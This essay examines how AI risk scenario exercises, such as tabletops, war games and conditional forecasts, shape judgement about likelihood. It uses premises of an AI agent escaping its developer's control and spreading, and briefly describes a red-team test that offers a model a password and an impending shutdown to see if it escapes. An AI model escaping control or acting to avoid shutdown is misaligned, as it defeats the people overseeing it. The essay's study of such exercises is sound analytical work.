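# Assuming the Event Happens: How AI Risk Scenario Exercises Help and Mislead Judgement

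## What it means to assume that an event happens

In an AI risk scenario exercise, people assume that a harmful event involving artificial intelligence happens, and work out what would follow or what they would do about it. In an invented example, a ministry official preparing an exercise for fifteen colleagues writes one sentence for them: within the next 18 months, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision) spreads beyond its developer's control, and the developer and the authorities need a week to contain it. That sentence is the premise, which the organiser tells participants to take as given.

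Real exercises start from similar premises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions that RAND, an American research organisation, ran on a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. They first learned that a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. One week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were still spreading.

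### Supposing, believing and predicting

To suppose the premise is to reason as if it were true without believing it. In *A Friendly Amendment to the Standard Analysis of Supposition*, Swanson mostly agrees with the usual philosophical account, in which a person who supposes something temporarily adds it to what she accepts and reasons as she would if she believed it. She drops the supposition when the session ends.

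Supposing that an agent has escaped is different from believing it, predicting it or finding it possible. If a participant believed it, she would leave the room and call the security service. If she predicted it, she would expect an escape by the deadline and could turn out to be wrong. If she only found it possible, she would not rule it out, but she need not reason from it at all. People can suppose the escape equally well whether they put the chance at one in a thousand or expect it by the spring.

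*Hypothetical revision and matter-of-fact supposition*, a philosophical paper on the logic of supposition, holds that any reasonable notion of supposition requires the supposed statement to count as true while the supposing lasts. A participant who keeps objecting that the developer would have caught the agent in time has stopped supposing. Organisers who ask people to hold back such objections are bracketing plausibility, which means that nobody disputes whether the event could or would happen during the exercise.

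Philosophers usually also distinguish supposing from imagining, as Strohminger notes in *Thinking About Supposition*. The ministry's staff can suppose that the escape happens without picturing it. An organiser who plays them a mock news bulletin wants them to imagine the escape too, and imagining an event can make people judge it more likely (the imagination effect).

People who assume an event for an exercise often work alongside people who expect it to happen. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that executives at several AI companies were rehearsing the political aftermath of a catastrophic AI event. A spokesperson for one of them, OpenAI, said that its scenarios "are not treated as inevitable", but many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. A company can rehearse an event that it does not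 forecast, even if some of its staff do forecast it. An outsider who knows only that a company is rehearsing an event can therefore infer little about how likely anyone there thinks it is.

### Possible, plausible, probable

An event is possible if nothing we know rules it out. Possibility in this sense has no degrees, and almost any event a scenario writer invents is possible. Plausibility is how well an event fits what we know about how things happen. It is plausible that an agent would spread by using stolen passwords, because many computer intrusions have worked that way, but implausible that it would persuade every system administrator in Europe to help it on the same afternoon. Probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person expects the event, given her evidence.

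A premise's plausibility can differ from its probability. Suppose the official writes a longer premise in which the agent escapes through a misconfigured test server on a Friday evening and copies itself to rented machines in three countries, while the engineer on call mistakes the traffic for a backup. Each step is the sort of thing that happens, so the story is very plausible. It is also much less probable than the short premise, because an agent could escape on other days and by other routes. Conversely, it is close to certain that some AI system will go wrong in the next 18 months in a way the ministry has not thought of, but that statement contains no chain of events that anyone could compare with experience.

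Researchers do not agree on a definition of plausibility. Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage (2022), in *The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context*, found that risk analysts use several, most of which treat it as an expression of uncertainty. Pendleton, Pritchard and colleagues (2026), in *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios*, define it psychologically, as how readily people can imagine a future, tell it as a story, share it and accept it as a candidate for action. They keep this separate from probability and warn that how easily people can imagine a future may not match the strength of the evidence for it. On their definition, an organisation could make a scenario more plausible by rehearsing it often, without any new evidence. That is a good reason to use the narrower sense of plausibility, as fit with what we know, when judging a premise.

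Ordinary speakers also do not always separate "plausible" from "probable". Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, showed 264 people with university degrees diagrams of the forces acting on COVID-19 deaths in England and on British house prices. Each person then gave a high and a low figure for a date some months ahead. One group gave "surprising" figures, another "plausible" ones and a third "probable" ones. For house prices, the average gap between high and low was about £174,000 to £213,000 in the "surprising" group, depending on how complex the diagram was. It was £83,000 to £100,000 in the "plausible" group and £66,000 to £85,000 in the "probable" group. The difference between the "plausible" and "probable" groups was statistically significant for house prices but not for COVID-19 deaths.

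These participants were not specialists and worked alone and online for about 20 minutes, so the result may not apply to a group of officials. It is still relevant to a statement that commonly opens exercises. In the *Exercise Brief Slide Deck Template* (2020) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, players read that the scenario "is plausible, and events occur as they are presented". The second half is a rule of the exercise, but "plausible" is a claim about the world, and some players will probably take it to mean that the event is fairly likely.

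### Probabilities under an assumption

Write A for the escape that the premise describes, and B for one possible consequence: card payments fail across the country for a day. P(A) is the probability of the escape and P(A and B) the probability that both things happen. P(B|A), read as "the probability of B given A", is the conditional probability of the payment failure if the escape happens. One formula connects them, so long as P(A) is greater than zero:

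P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

If the ministry puts P(A) at 3% and P(B|A) at 40%, then P(A and B) is 0.03 × 0.40, or 1.2%. Both events together cannot be more probable than the escape alone, because every case of both is also a case of the escape. Judging otherwise is the conjunction fallacy. *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2022) quotes Thomas Bayes, who in 1763 described P(B|A) as the probability of the later event "on the supposition the first happens".

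Discussing an event's consequences can affect estimates of P(B|A), but P(B|A) places no limit on P(A). The 40% could stay the same even if the chance of an escape were three in 100,000 instead of three in 100. A detailed and convincing account of how payments would fail is therefore no reason to think the escape is more likely. Because P(B|A) is defined only when P(A) exceeds zero, a participant who thinks the escape is strictly impossible has no P(B|A) to report. A facilitator who wants conditional numbers therefore needs everyone to grant that the event is possible, however unlikely.

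### Learning of the event, or bringing it about

Participants asked to suppose that an agent has escaped can do so in two ways. They can reason as if they had learned of the escape, which is then evidence about its causes and about anything else with the same causes. Philosophers call this indicative supposition. In subjunctive supposition, participants instead reason as if something from outside had caused the escape and left everything before it unchanged.

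Eva and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Kennedy assassination. If we suppose that Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, we conclude that someone else did, since Kennedy was certainly shot. If we suppose instead that Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, we conclude that Kennedy would have left Dallas unharmed.

*A causal theory of suppositional reasoning* (Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski, 2026) illustrates the difference between learning that an event happened and supposing it with the example of an office building that has a 0.5% chance of a fire. The alarm sounds in 98% of fires and 15% of the time when there is no fire. A worker who learns that the alarm has gone off should raise her belief in a fire from 0.5% to 3.2%. If she supposes that something simply set the alarm off, her belief in a fire stays at 0.5%, because on that supposition the alarm no longer depends on whether anything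 is burning. In both cases she expects people to evacuate with 98% probability, because evacuation depends on the alarm and not on what triggered it.

The ministry's premise works the same way. Suppose the ministry thinks there is a 20% chance that weak containment is widespread among AI developers. The chance of the escape is 10% if it is widespread and 1.25% if it is not, which gives the 3% used above (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.0125). Suppose also that a second developer's agent has the same chances of escaping, and that only the shared weakness links the two escapes. Payments have a 5% chance of failing if there is no escape, and weak containment affects them only through an escape.

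| Judgement | Before supposing anything | Escape learned of | Escape brought about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak containment is widespread | 20% | 67% | 20% |
| The second developer also loses control of an agent | 3% | 7% | 3% |
| Card payments fail for a day | 6% | 40% | 40% |

The 67% is the share of escapes that come from a world of weak containment (0.02 out of 0.03). Updating to this figure more than doubles the chance of a second escape. A team that treats the premise as news would therefore phone the other developers and keep some staff in reserve, while a team that treats it as an event added to an otherwise unchanged world would assign everyone to the first agent. Both have reasoned correctly, but an organiser who doesn't notice that they interpreted the premise differently will look for a policy disagreement that doesn't exist. Choosing between "has escaped" and "were to escape" may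 not prevent this, because the grammar of a supposition does not always match its sense, as Gebharter and colleagues point out.

Both readings appear in the RAND sessions. Smith and colleagues set the crisis 12 to 18 months ahead and told players to assume that technology, geopolitics and known vulnerabilities would be much as they are now unless the scenario stated otherwise. This keeps a two-hour discussion focused on present arrangements, and it encourages the reading in which the rest of the world stays fixed. But in all four sessions the players wanted to know who was behind the attack and whether similar attacks would follow, and to answer those questions they had to treat the attack as evidence.

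### Four settings

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which participants, often in assigned roles, respond to an unfolding fictional crisis. CISA's *Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023) ties the discussion to an organisation's current policies, plans and procedures. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US emergency management agency FEMA, sets out a basic form in which the scenario brings players up to a simulated present and does not change during the exercise. Participants assume that the event has occurred and that the facilitator's facts are true. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three such sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals exploited FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that their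 government had backed.

In a war game, two or more sides make decisions that affect one another. Cyber and Specialist Operations Command's *8 facts to level up your knowledge on wargames* (2024), a British military guide, defines war games partly by how events and players' decisions affect each other. Britain's Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub places tabletops and war games on one spectrum that ends in the fully adversarial game. War gamers assume a starting position and a set of rules, so the escape might be the opening situation, or it might happen only if the player in charge of the developer cuts the testing budget. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising. The game's designers wanted to explore plausible AI futures and raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so they hoped to change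 what players think about the real world as well as how they would act in the fictional one.

A red-team scenario is a situation built to provoke a failure in an organisation or an AI model. Curi mentions red-teaming for worst cases as part of the companies' planning. To test a model for the ministry's kind of escape, engineers might leave the password to an outside server within its reach and tell it that a shutdown is due that night. The engineers assume the opportunity and the pressure, and test whether the model takes the opportunity.

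In conditional forecasting, people estimate P(B|A), the probability that an event B happens if another event A does. For example, A might be an agent escaping within 18 months, and B a payment failure in the week after the escape. The forecaster should normally treat A as something she has learned, because people can check her forecast only in a world where the escape happened, along with whatever caused it.

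### Response questions and likelihood questions

A response question is about what people would do, or would lack, if an event happened. For example, who can order a data centre to disconnect, and does that person have a deputy at weekends? A likelihood question is about how probable an event is. Conditional forecasters answer a likelihood question about event B on the assumption that event A happens, so their answer is not an estimate of how probable A is.

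RAND's researchers built their sessions around questions about how to respond to the event. Smith and colleagues wanted to know what information players looked for, what capabilities they wished they had and what plans should be written in advance. Girven, who describes 52 sessions across nine scenarios in the same programme, says the goal was "not prediction but preparedness". Shamir and colleagues report answers of this kind from the European sessions. Officials who had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis spent their time debating what they were facing, and because they had no technical experts of their own, they had to rely on the developer's account of its model.

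A gap like that exists whether the probability of the event is 3% or 0.003%, and if it takes only an afternoon to close, nobody needs to settle the probability first. For an expensive remedy, the probability matters. Suppose a permanent containment team would cost the ministry £2 million over the 18 months and would save £100 million in an escape. The expected saving is £3 million if the probability of an escape is 3%, which justifies the cost, but only £1 million if the probability is 1%, which does not. The ministry can learn from its exercise whether such a team would help, but it needs a separate estimate of P(A) before it decides to pay for one.

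## Deciding whether to set plausibility aside

Asking participants to assume the event happens saves time. Without that rule, the ministry's fifteen officials could spend a whole session on whether the developer would have caught the agent, and never discuss who can order a data centre to disconnect. They reach that question if the rule is in place, but some of them may leave thinking an escape is more likely than they did before, and ask for money on that basis. Crisis gamers were arguing about this by 1964. In the 2000s, philosophers of technology had a related argument about how much thought people should give to futures that may never come.

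### The 1964 argument at RAND

A crisis game is a war game about a confrontation, usually between governments. Teams in separate rooms write down their moves, and a control group decides what happens next and tells each team the new situation. In 1964 Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones argued about the strengths and weaknesses of such games in drafts they sent through RAND's internal mail, according to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), a blog post on the history of gaming. *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991) reprinted the exchange because Levine thought the issues still mattered.

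Levine feared that playing a plausible scenario would make it seem probable. Players come to know one crisis in detail, so it feels more real than the crises they did not play. He also complained of "ersatz history", meaning scenarios that depart a long way from present events, and of "ersatz people", meaning players who do not resemble the leaders they stand in for. He expected readers to treat results as evidence when they had no value as evidence. If writers word a game result like a confirmed policy conclusion, he wrote, "there is a substantial chance that it will be so read".

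The economist Schelling defended games by arguing that they produce behaviour that a single analyst, or a team working together, cannot generate by thinking about it. He held that a game needs at least two separate decision centres, and that neither can listen to the other's planning, have all of the other's information, or know directly what the other has decided. Under those conditions people misread each other, bluff, bargain and threaten. In the ministry's case, the organiser could put the developer's executives in one room and the officials in another. The executives might hold back their report for six hours while they check the logs, and the officials might take the silence for concealment, a misunderstanding that would not arise if everyone sat at one table.

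Schelling also thought that games could show how obvious something is. Someone who hides a face in a picture cannot judge how hard it is to find, because she already knows where it is, so she has to show the picture to somebody else. Similarly, a scenario writer who knows that the shutdown order needs the signature of a man on leave has to watch her colleagues play to learn whether they would notice. Schelling held this view of games for decades. Lytwyn, in *Understanding Future Conflict Escalation Dynamics with Analytic Gaming*, quotes a 1987 statement in which he describes using them to "think through critical details under hypothetical circumstances".

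Neither of these benefits depends on how probable the crisis is, which is a good reason to set plausibility aside during play. But Schelling's argument does not answer Levine's fear about belief, because the same players could discover a real misunderstanding and also overestimate the chance of the crisis that produced it. The argument from separate decision centres also applies to fewer exercises than organisers might like, because many AI tabletops, including the Robot Insurgency sessions, seat the players on one council. Such exercises can show whether a group notices the missing signature, but not how two groups would misread each other.

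In answer to the complaint about ersatz history, Jones wrote that designers could get plausible and "not improbable" scenarios for three or four years ahead by starting from current newspapers and adding only future equipment. For example, Israel and its Arab neighbours had long been in dispute and probably still would be in 1970, as would Greece and Turkey over Cyprus. He did not claim that such scenarios were a perfect guide to which forces to buy, but he could think of worse procedures, such as refighting the last war.

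He was right about both disputes. But a lasting quarrel makes a crisis over it plausible without showing how probable any particular crisis is. The method also suits some subjects better than others. It suited the Cyprus case, where the quarrel was old and the new equipment was incidental. In the ministry's premise, whether an escape could happen at all depends largely on what next year's agents can do, so the part Jones proposed to add at the end most needs an argument.

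Twenty-one years later, Jones (1985), in *On Free-Form Gaming*, described a practice that partly answers Levine. Almost every opening scenario describes events that the players believe they would have handled better, and gamers call arguing about those events "fighting the scenario". Jones asked teams to "consciously defer judgments on scenario plausibility" until the critique after the game, since the argument wastes time and nobody can change past events. The scenario writer and the control group keep judging plausibility throughout, the writer by asking the sponsor what players will accept as a real possibility and the control group by listening to the teams' debates. The players suspend their judgement only for the few hours of the game, so an organiser who adopts the practice should also give them time to return to plausibility afterwards.

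Jones called findings from free-form games, in which no fixed formula decides the outcomes, "suggestive only", and said the games cannot be used to predict future events confidently. This limit follows from his own procedure, in which the control group picks a development at each turn that the players will find plausible and that raises a useful problem, but that need not be the most likely one. If the group does this three times, and each development has a 40% chance given what came before, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, even if everyone in the room found every step reasonable.

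### How much a game's result can prove

RAND's own history supports Levine's warning about evidence. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes the organisation's first political-military simulations, the Cold War Games of the 1950s. The mathematics and social science divisions both wanted to understand how nuclear weapons changed war and international politics, but in the games the mathematicians were quick to launch them while the social scientists held back. A reader who saw only one division's results could have drawn a confident conclusion about nuclear crises that the other division's results contradicted.

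Some organisations have wanted a particular answer from a game. Brewer (1974), in *Gaming*, mentions that Japan's Total War Research Institute used games before Pearl Harbor to bolster a position. Jones describes a milder form, in which a control group steers play towards a conclusion chosen in advance and someone later cites the game as proof that the idea works. Setting plausibility aside makes this easier, because players have agreed not to object that the opponent would have to be "incredibly stupid".

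Even honest gamers wanted to draw practical conclusions. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) reported on three RAND games from the same year as the exchange, and one aim was to infer what military forces a crisis would require. The memorandum's acknowledgements name Jones as a principal in the series and Levine as a participant. What a crisis would require is a response question, but the case for buying the forces also depends on how likely the crisis is. Brewer quotes the game theorist Martin Shubik, who called forecasting and contingency planning "related but extremely different activities". A planner may care a great deal about an event she doesn't expect, while a forecaster may care only about accuracy, whether or not the event matters.

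Officials have sometimes given a game too little attention. The science magazine Nautilus describes a game that Americans played after Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution in August 1964, which looked six months ahead in Southeast Asia. The players ruled out a nuclear attack, North Vietnam countered every American move despite its losses, and the teams ended in a quagmire, with a political crisis at home and no plausible route to victory. Nautilus calls this game, and an earlier one that predicted protests against American bombing, prescient and futile. The case is a fair reason not to ignore games altogether, but it is weak evidence that games predict well, because people remember these two for having come true and nobody has compared them with the games from those years that did not.

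Some political scientists now treat war games as evidence, with conditions. *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) proposes them as a method for studying rare events that researchers can seldom observe. Schneider told the Hoover Institution that she had to publish her game's design and data so that others could replicate it, which generally does not happen in the US Defense Department. A replicated series of games can support a claim about what players do once a crisis has begun, but not about how often such crises begin, because the designer put the crisis there.

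### Nordmann's objection

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to a habit of reasoning that can occur without a game. He was writing about the debate over whether nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) might one day remove people's physical and mental limits, and he criticised both supporters and opponents of that prospect.

1. A speaker opens with a development that is merely possible: if nanotechnology lets people redesign their own bodies.
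2. She goes on to a consequence that seems to demand an answer now: then society must decide who may have the treatment.
3. By the second half of the sentence, she and her listeners treat the development as something that is coming, although nobody has given a reason to think it any likelier.
4. Ethical concern is scarce, and people who spend it on this consequence have less of it for developments already under way.
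5. They should therefore not spend it on incredible futures.

*Against nanoethics*, a blog post on the argument, calls the slide from "if" to "then" the central rhetorical trick of speculative ethics. The slide is a logical mistake, because "if A happens, B follows" and "A is possible" together show only that B is possible. The ministry put the chance of an escape at 3%, and the chance of a payment failure after an escape at 40%. Participants who spend an afternoon on the payments may forget the 3% and remember only the 40%.

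In an exercise that sets plausibility aside, the organiser reads out the condition (the "if") in a minute, forbids argument about it, and gives the rest of the day to the consequences (the "then"). Nordmann criticised only those discussions of enhancement technology that construct and validate an incredible future before praising or condemning it. An organiser can reply that she constructs a future without validating it. That reply is harder to defend if she tells players on her opening slide that the scenario is plausible, as CISA's template does.

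Psychologists have run experiments on whether people really do drop the "if". The point about scarcity would stand even if nobody did. Fifteen officials who spend a day on a scenario about an escaped agent use up fifteen working days that they could have spent on systems the ministry already runs. In a passage quoted by the technology-assessment scholar Armin Grunwald, Nordmann and Arie Rip complained in 2009 that most nanoethics was too futuristic. They said it dealt with devices that could read people's thoughts and neglected small, continuing changes that mattered more ethically.

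In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache opposed confining ethical debate to likely futures. She noted that if an outcome would be harmful enough, cost-benefit analysis favours preparing for it even when it is very unlikely. This is a strong answer to the fourth and fifth steps. If concern is scarce, people should put it where it does most good, and probability is only one of the factors that determine where that is. But people who follow Roache's argument still need at least a rough bound on a disaster's probability, because an unlikely disaster deserves preparation only if it isn't too unlikely for its size.

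Grunwald conceded that, if the criticism was right, large parts of nanoethics were misguided. He proposed treating such work as explorative philosophy instead of applied ethics. Philosophers would then think through what a technology could mean without claiming to settle what anyone should do about it now. An exercise organiser can take the same approach by promising her sponsor a list of gaps and open questions, but not if she has also promised a recommendation on next year's budget.

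### When the likelihood can wait

Roache's point about cost can be turned into a test. Write c for the cost of a preparation, L for the loss if the event happens, r for the share of that loss that the preparation would remove, and p for the probability of the event during the period that the preparation covers. Without the preparation, the expected loss is pL. With it, the ministry pays c for certain and still expects to lose p(1 − r)L. Preparing is the cheaper course when

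c + p(1 − r)L < pL

which simplifies to c < prL, or

p > c / (rL)

In an invented case, a standing agreement with cloud companies would cost the ministry £2 million over 18 months. An escape would cost the country £1 billion, and the agreement would reduce that loss by a fifth, or £200 million. The threshold probability is therefore 2/200, or 1%.

To decide about the agreement, the ministry only needs to know whether p is above or below 1%. The organiser can leave the probability open if every credible estimate lies on the same side of 1%.

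| Credible estimates of p | Compared with the 1% threshold | What the ministry can do |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 10% | All above | Sign the agreement and leave p open |
| 0.01% to 0.5% | All below | Decline the agreement and leave p open |
| 0.3% to 4% | On both sides | Work on p before deciding |

The estimates in the top row differ by a factor of five, but the decision is the same whichever is right. The ministry does need to debate which estimate is right in the bottom row, because the answer could change its decision.

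The threshold is only as reliable as the figures used to calculate it. An exercise can help estimate r, because players find out what the agreement would let them do, but they will rarely agree on a single number. If r could be anything from 0.1 to 0.4, the threshold runs from 2% down to 0.5%. The estimates of p, between 1.5% and 5%, were all above the original 1% threshold, but some fall below 2%, so the ministry has to go back to the likelihood question or find out more about the agreement. The cost c should include the officials' time as well as the invoice, which takes account of Nordmann's point that concern is scarce. The test also compares average costs, so a ministry that would pay extra to avoid a very large loss will want to act at a lower probability.

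An estimate should count as credible only if the person giving it can say what evidence supports it, because someone can always name a figure on the other side of the threshold. If Levine was right about how play affects belief, the organiser should collect these estimates before the session.

A bigger imagined disaster can make likelihood harder to set aside, because it lowers the threshold to a level where no one has good estimates. If L rises from £1 billion to £1 trillion, the threshold for the £2 million agreement falls from 1% to one in 100,000. But few people could give evidence that the chance of so large a disaster is above one in 100,000 rather than below it, and nobody may know whether an agreement designed for a smaller crisis would still remove a fifth of the loss. The agreement is therefore not obviously worth buying, despite the lower threshold.

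### Three decisions

An exercise might show that the official who can order a disconnection has no deputy at weekends. Training one and paying for a rota would cost £20,000. The deputy would also be useful in a power failure or an ordinary cyberattack. The ministry puts the chance of needing her for one of those at 10%, with a saving of £1 million if it happens, so the expected saving is £100,000 without counting AI. When a measure helps in several kinds of crisis, the ministry adds up p × r × L across them. Here the sum exceeds the cost even if the chance of an escape is zero, so the organiser can leave that chance open. Nordmann could hardly object to this spending, since he argued in later work that people respond better to surprises when they have adaptive institutions and learn quickly, and a weekend deputy is a small part of such an institution. But he might fairly ask why the ministry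 used a scenario about an escaped agent, when an exercise about a power cut could have exposed the same gap without influencing anyone's view of how likely an escape is.

Suppose, by contrast, that a national system for cutting data centres off from the network would cost £150 million, which the government could not recover, and would save £5 billion if an escape happened during its ten-year life. The system is worth building if the chance of an escape in that decade is above 3%. Some experts put the chance at 1% and others at 6%, and the government considers the two figures equally likely to be right. The average is 3.5%, so building the system has an expected gain of £25 million.

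But the government could pay for research that would show within two and a half years which figure is right. If it waits and the figure is 1%, it saves its £150 million. If the figure is 6%, it builds the system late, with a quarter of the danger period gone, and still gains about £75 million. Since the two figures are equally likely, waiting is worth about £38 million before the cost of the research, compared with £25 million for building at once. So an average likelihood above the threshold isn't enough to justify an irreversible measure, and the government has good reason to learn more about the likelihood before committing. The same caution applies to irreversible measures with no clear price, such as a permanent power to shut down computers without a court order.

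In the remaining case, the one Nordmann had most in mind, the ministry has £2 million left in its budget. It could spend the money either on the agreement with the cloud companies or on better defences against criminals who use AI to make fraudulent benefit claims. The fraud defences would save £20 million if a large fraud occurred, and the ministry puts the chance of that at 30%, so the expected saving is £6 million. The agreement would save £200 million if an escape occurred, so the probability of an escape would have to be at least 3% for the agreement to match the fraud defences.

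The threshold has tripled because the fraud defences compete for the same money. If credible estimates of the probability of an escape range from 1.5% to 5%, everybody can accept that the agreement is worth £2 million and still disagree about whether to buy it instead of the fraud defences. Neither an exercise on the escape nor one on the fraud would settle the choice. The officials need estimates of both probabilities, made outside the two exercises and on the same terms.

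## Writing the premise

Once the ministry has decided to run its exercise, someone has to write the premise, which the fifteen officials will take as given. The writer chooses where in the chain of events to begin, how much history to supply, what stays as it is today and how extreme the event may be. These choices determine what the officials can learn. They also affect how likely an escape seems, because a detail that gives the officials something definite to respond to often makes the story more convincing, even though it makes it less probable.

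### Where to begin and what to keep

An escape unfolds over several days. The agent leaves a server and copies itself elsewhere, somebody notices odd traffic, the developer investigates and tells the ministry, and card payments fail. Players cannot test anything that happens before the session starts. If it starts when payments fail, they can practise restoring payments, but the writer has already decided how quickly the developer reported the escape. If it starts with the odd traffic, they can find out whether a report would reach the right people, but they may run out of time before payments fail. A sensible starting point is just before the first decision the organiser wants to watch.

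The ministry's one-sentence premise also fixes the ending, which is that containment takes a week. From that, the officials can tell how serious the escape is. But if the organiser wants to know whether they could have contained the agent in three days, she shouldn't tell them that it takes a week.

Players need only the history they would know in their jobs at that point in the scenario. Each extra event gives them another reason to dispute the scenario. Too much history can also give away the answer. If a ministry would first hear that a developer had lost control of some machines, a briefing that begins with an escaped AI agent tells players what they should have to work out for themselves. RAND left players to work this out in its Robot Insurgency sessions by not mentioning AI agents at the start.

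The writer also decides what to hold fixed. *AI Scenarios 2030*, by the British government's science office (GO-Science), builds five narratives by combining six critical uncertainties in different ways. It leaves out any new UK government policy so that officials can test policies against the narratives. The ministry can similarly hold its own staff and legal powers fixed, then ask what a new power would have changed. It can't hold AI fixed, however. If the writer gives the escaped agent next year's abilities, she should also give the defenders next year's tools. Otherwise the officials may lose only because the agent had newer technology.

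### How extreme the event may be

Some writers deliberately include outcomes more extreme than they expect. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, chose the five scenarios in *The future of AI* partly to provoke thought. They range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. In Intuitive Logics, a widely used scenario-planning method, participants name the two most extreme outcomes they still find plausible. Its supporters think that asking for "plausible" outcomes lets people consider a wider range than they would call probable.

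The experiment on COVID-19 deaths and house prices by Derbyshire and colleagues suggests that asking for "plausible" rather than "probable" values does little to widen the range people consider. The median British house cost £264,244 at the time. The average high figure for a year later was £311,000 to £316,000 among people asked for a "plausible" value and £299,000 to £316,000 among those asked for a "probable" one, and the difference was not significant. Among people asked for a "surprising" value, the average was £366,000 to £403,000. The "plausible" group's low figures for house prices were, however, somewhat lower than the "probable" group's.

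The researchers also varied how many causes their diagrams showed. Participants recognised the fuller diagrams as more complex but did not give a significantly wider range of values after seeing them. A writer therefore shouldn't count on extra causes to widen the range her colleagues consider. If she wants to know how long containment might take at worst, she could ask them for a surprising figure. If one of them says five weeks, she still has to work out how it could take that long.

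### What each detail does to the probability

The conjunction rule, under which two events together cannot be more probable than either alone, also covers longer stories. The probability of a whole story is the probability of its first detail multiplied by the probability of each later one, given everything before it:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂|A₁) × … × P(Aₙ|A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁)

An added detail can only lower the probability or leave it unchanged, because no factor can exceed 1. Suppose the ministry's writer adds five details to the escape, each 60% likely given the escape and the details before it. The last column is calculated from the ministry's 3% probability for the escape itself.

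| Detail added | Story so far, if an escape happens | Story so far, overall |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves through a misconfigured test server | 60% | 1.8% |
| It leaves outside office hours | 36% | 1.1% |
| It copies itself to rented machines abroad | 22% | 0.6% |
| The engineer on call mistakes the traffic for a backup | 13% | 0.4% |
| The ministry hears more than 24 hours later | 8% | 0.2% |

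Each detail is more likely than not, but all five together describe only about 8% of escapes. A reader may still find the full story more convincing than the bare statement that an agent escapes, because she can see how the escape would happen.

The multiplication can also mislead a sceptic. The story's low probability doesn't show that escapes are rare, because 92% of them happen in some other way. A sceptic who treats all five details as necessary steps will put the chance of an escape at 0.2% when she should put it at 3%.

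### The forecasters in Istanbul

In 1983 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman reported experiments on whether people follow the conjunction rule when they judge future events. In April 1982 they asked 245 Canadian undergraduates how likely certain events were in 1983, with nine possible answers ranging from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. Half judged a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The others judged an earthquake in California that would cause a flood with the same death toll. The geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very high answers, was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood. Every flood of the second kind is also one of the first kind, so under the conjunction rule the second figure should not have been higher.

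That July the researchers put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and their average was 0.14%. The other group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a suspension, and their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high. In another question, the average estimate was 0.22% for a 30% fall in American oil consumption and 0.36% for the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Both differences were statistically significant.

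Tversky and Kahneman argued that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is, given its cause, than how likely the two are together, and that the higher conditional figure pulls up their estimate for the combination. Another of their experiments supports this. They asked whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55, and 58% of respondents chose the combination. Only 29% did when the question combined one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age.

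Scenario writers naturally choose details that explain one another, and these details mislead people most. Tversky and Kahneman found that naming a motive tends to make an act seem more likely when the motive explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself and would not have occurred to the reader. A detail such as an engineer mistaking an escape for a backup probably meets all three conditions.

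### What respondents took "probable" to mean

Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. The two groups' average estimates cannot both have been right, but the experiment does not show which was further off. Perhaps the people who judged only the suspension of relations did not think of Poland, so their estimate of 0.14% was too low. In that case, the added detail reminded the other group of a real danger. Breaking a general possibility into specific cases, which psychologists call unpacking, often raises estimates in this way.

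Other critics doubt that respondents were judging probability at all. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The ‘Conjunction Fallacy’ Revisited*, re-examined Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, which describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Between 80% and 90% of the original participants judged it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. Hertwig and Gigerenzer argued that people expect what they are told to be relevant. Linda's description would be irrelevant to a purely mathematical question, so readers take "probable" to mean something like "plausible" or "credible". The longer statement is more credible, so people who read the question that way and choose it have made no mistake.

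To test this, they gave the problem to 18 students in Munich and then asked them to explain "probability" to an imaginary person who didn't know the word. Fifteen students ranked the combination above one of its parts, which replicates the original result. Only seven of the group's 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of those 15 students gave no mathematical paraphrase. The sample is small, but the findings suggest that the wording explains much of the Linda result.

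The wording explains less of the forecasting results, because those participants chose from a list of percentages. Tversky and Kahneman also found the error without using the word "probable". They asked 147 students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure was higher in 65% of the answers. When asked about rolling a die, 63% of 59 people preferred to bet on a sequence of six results rather than on only the first five of those results.

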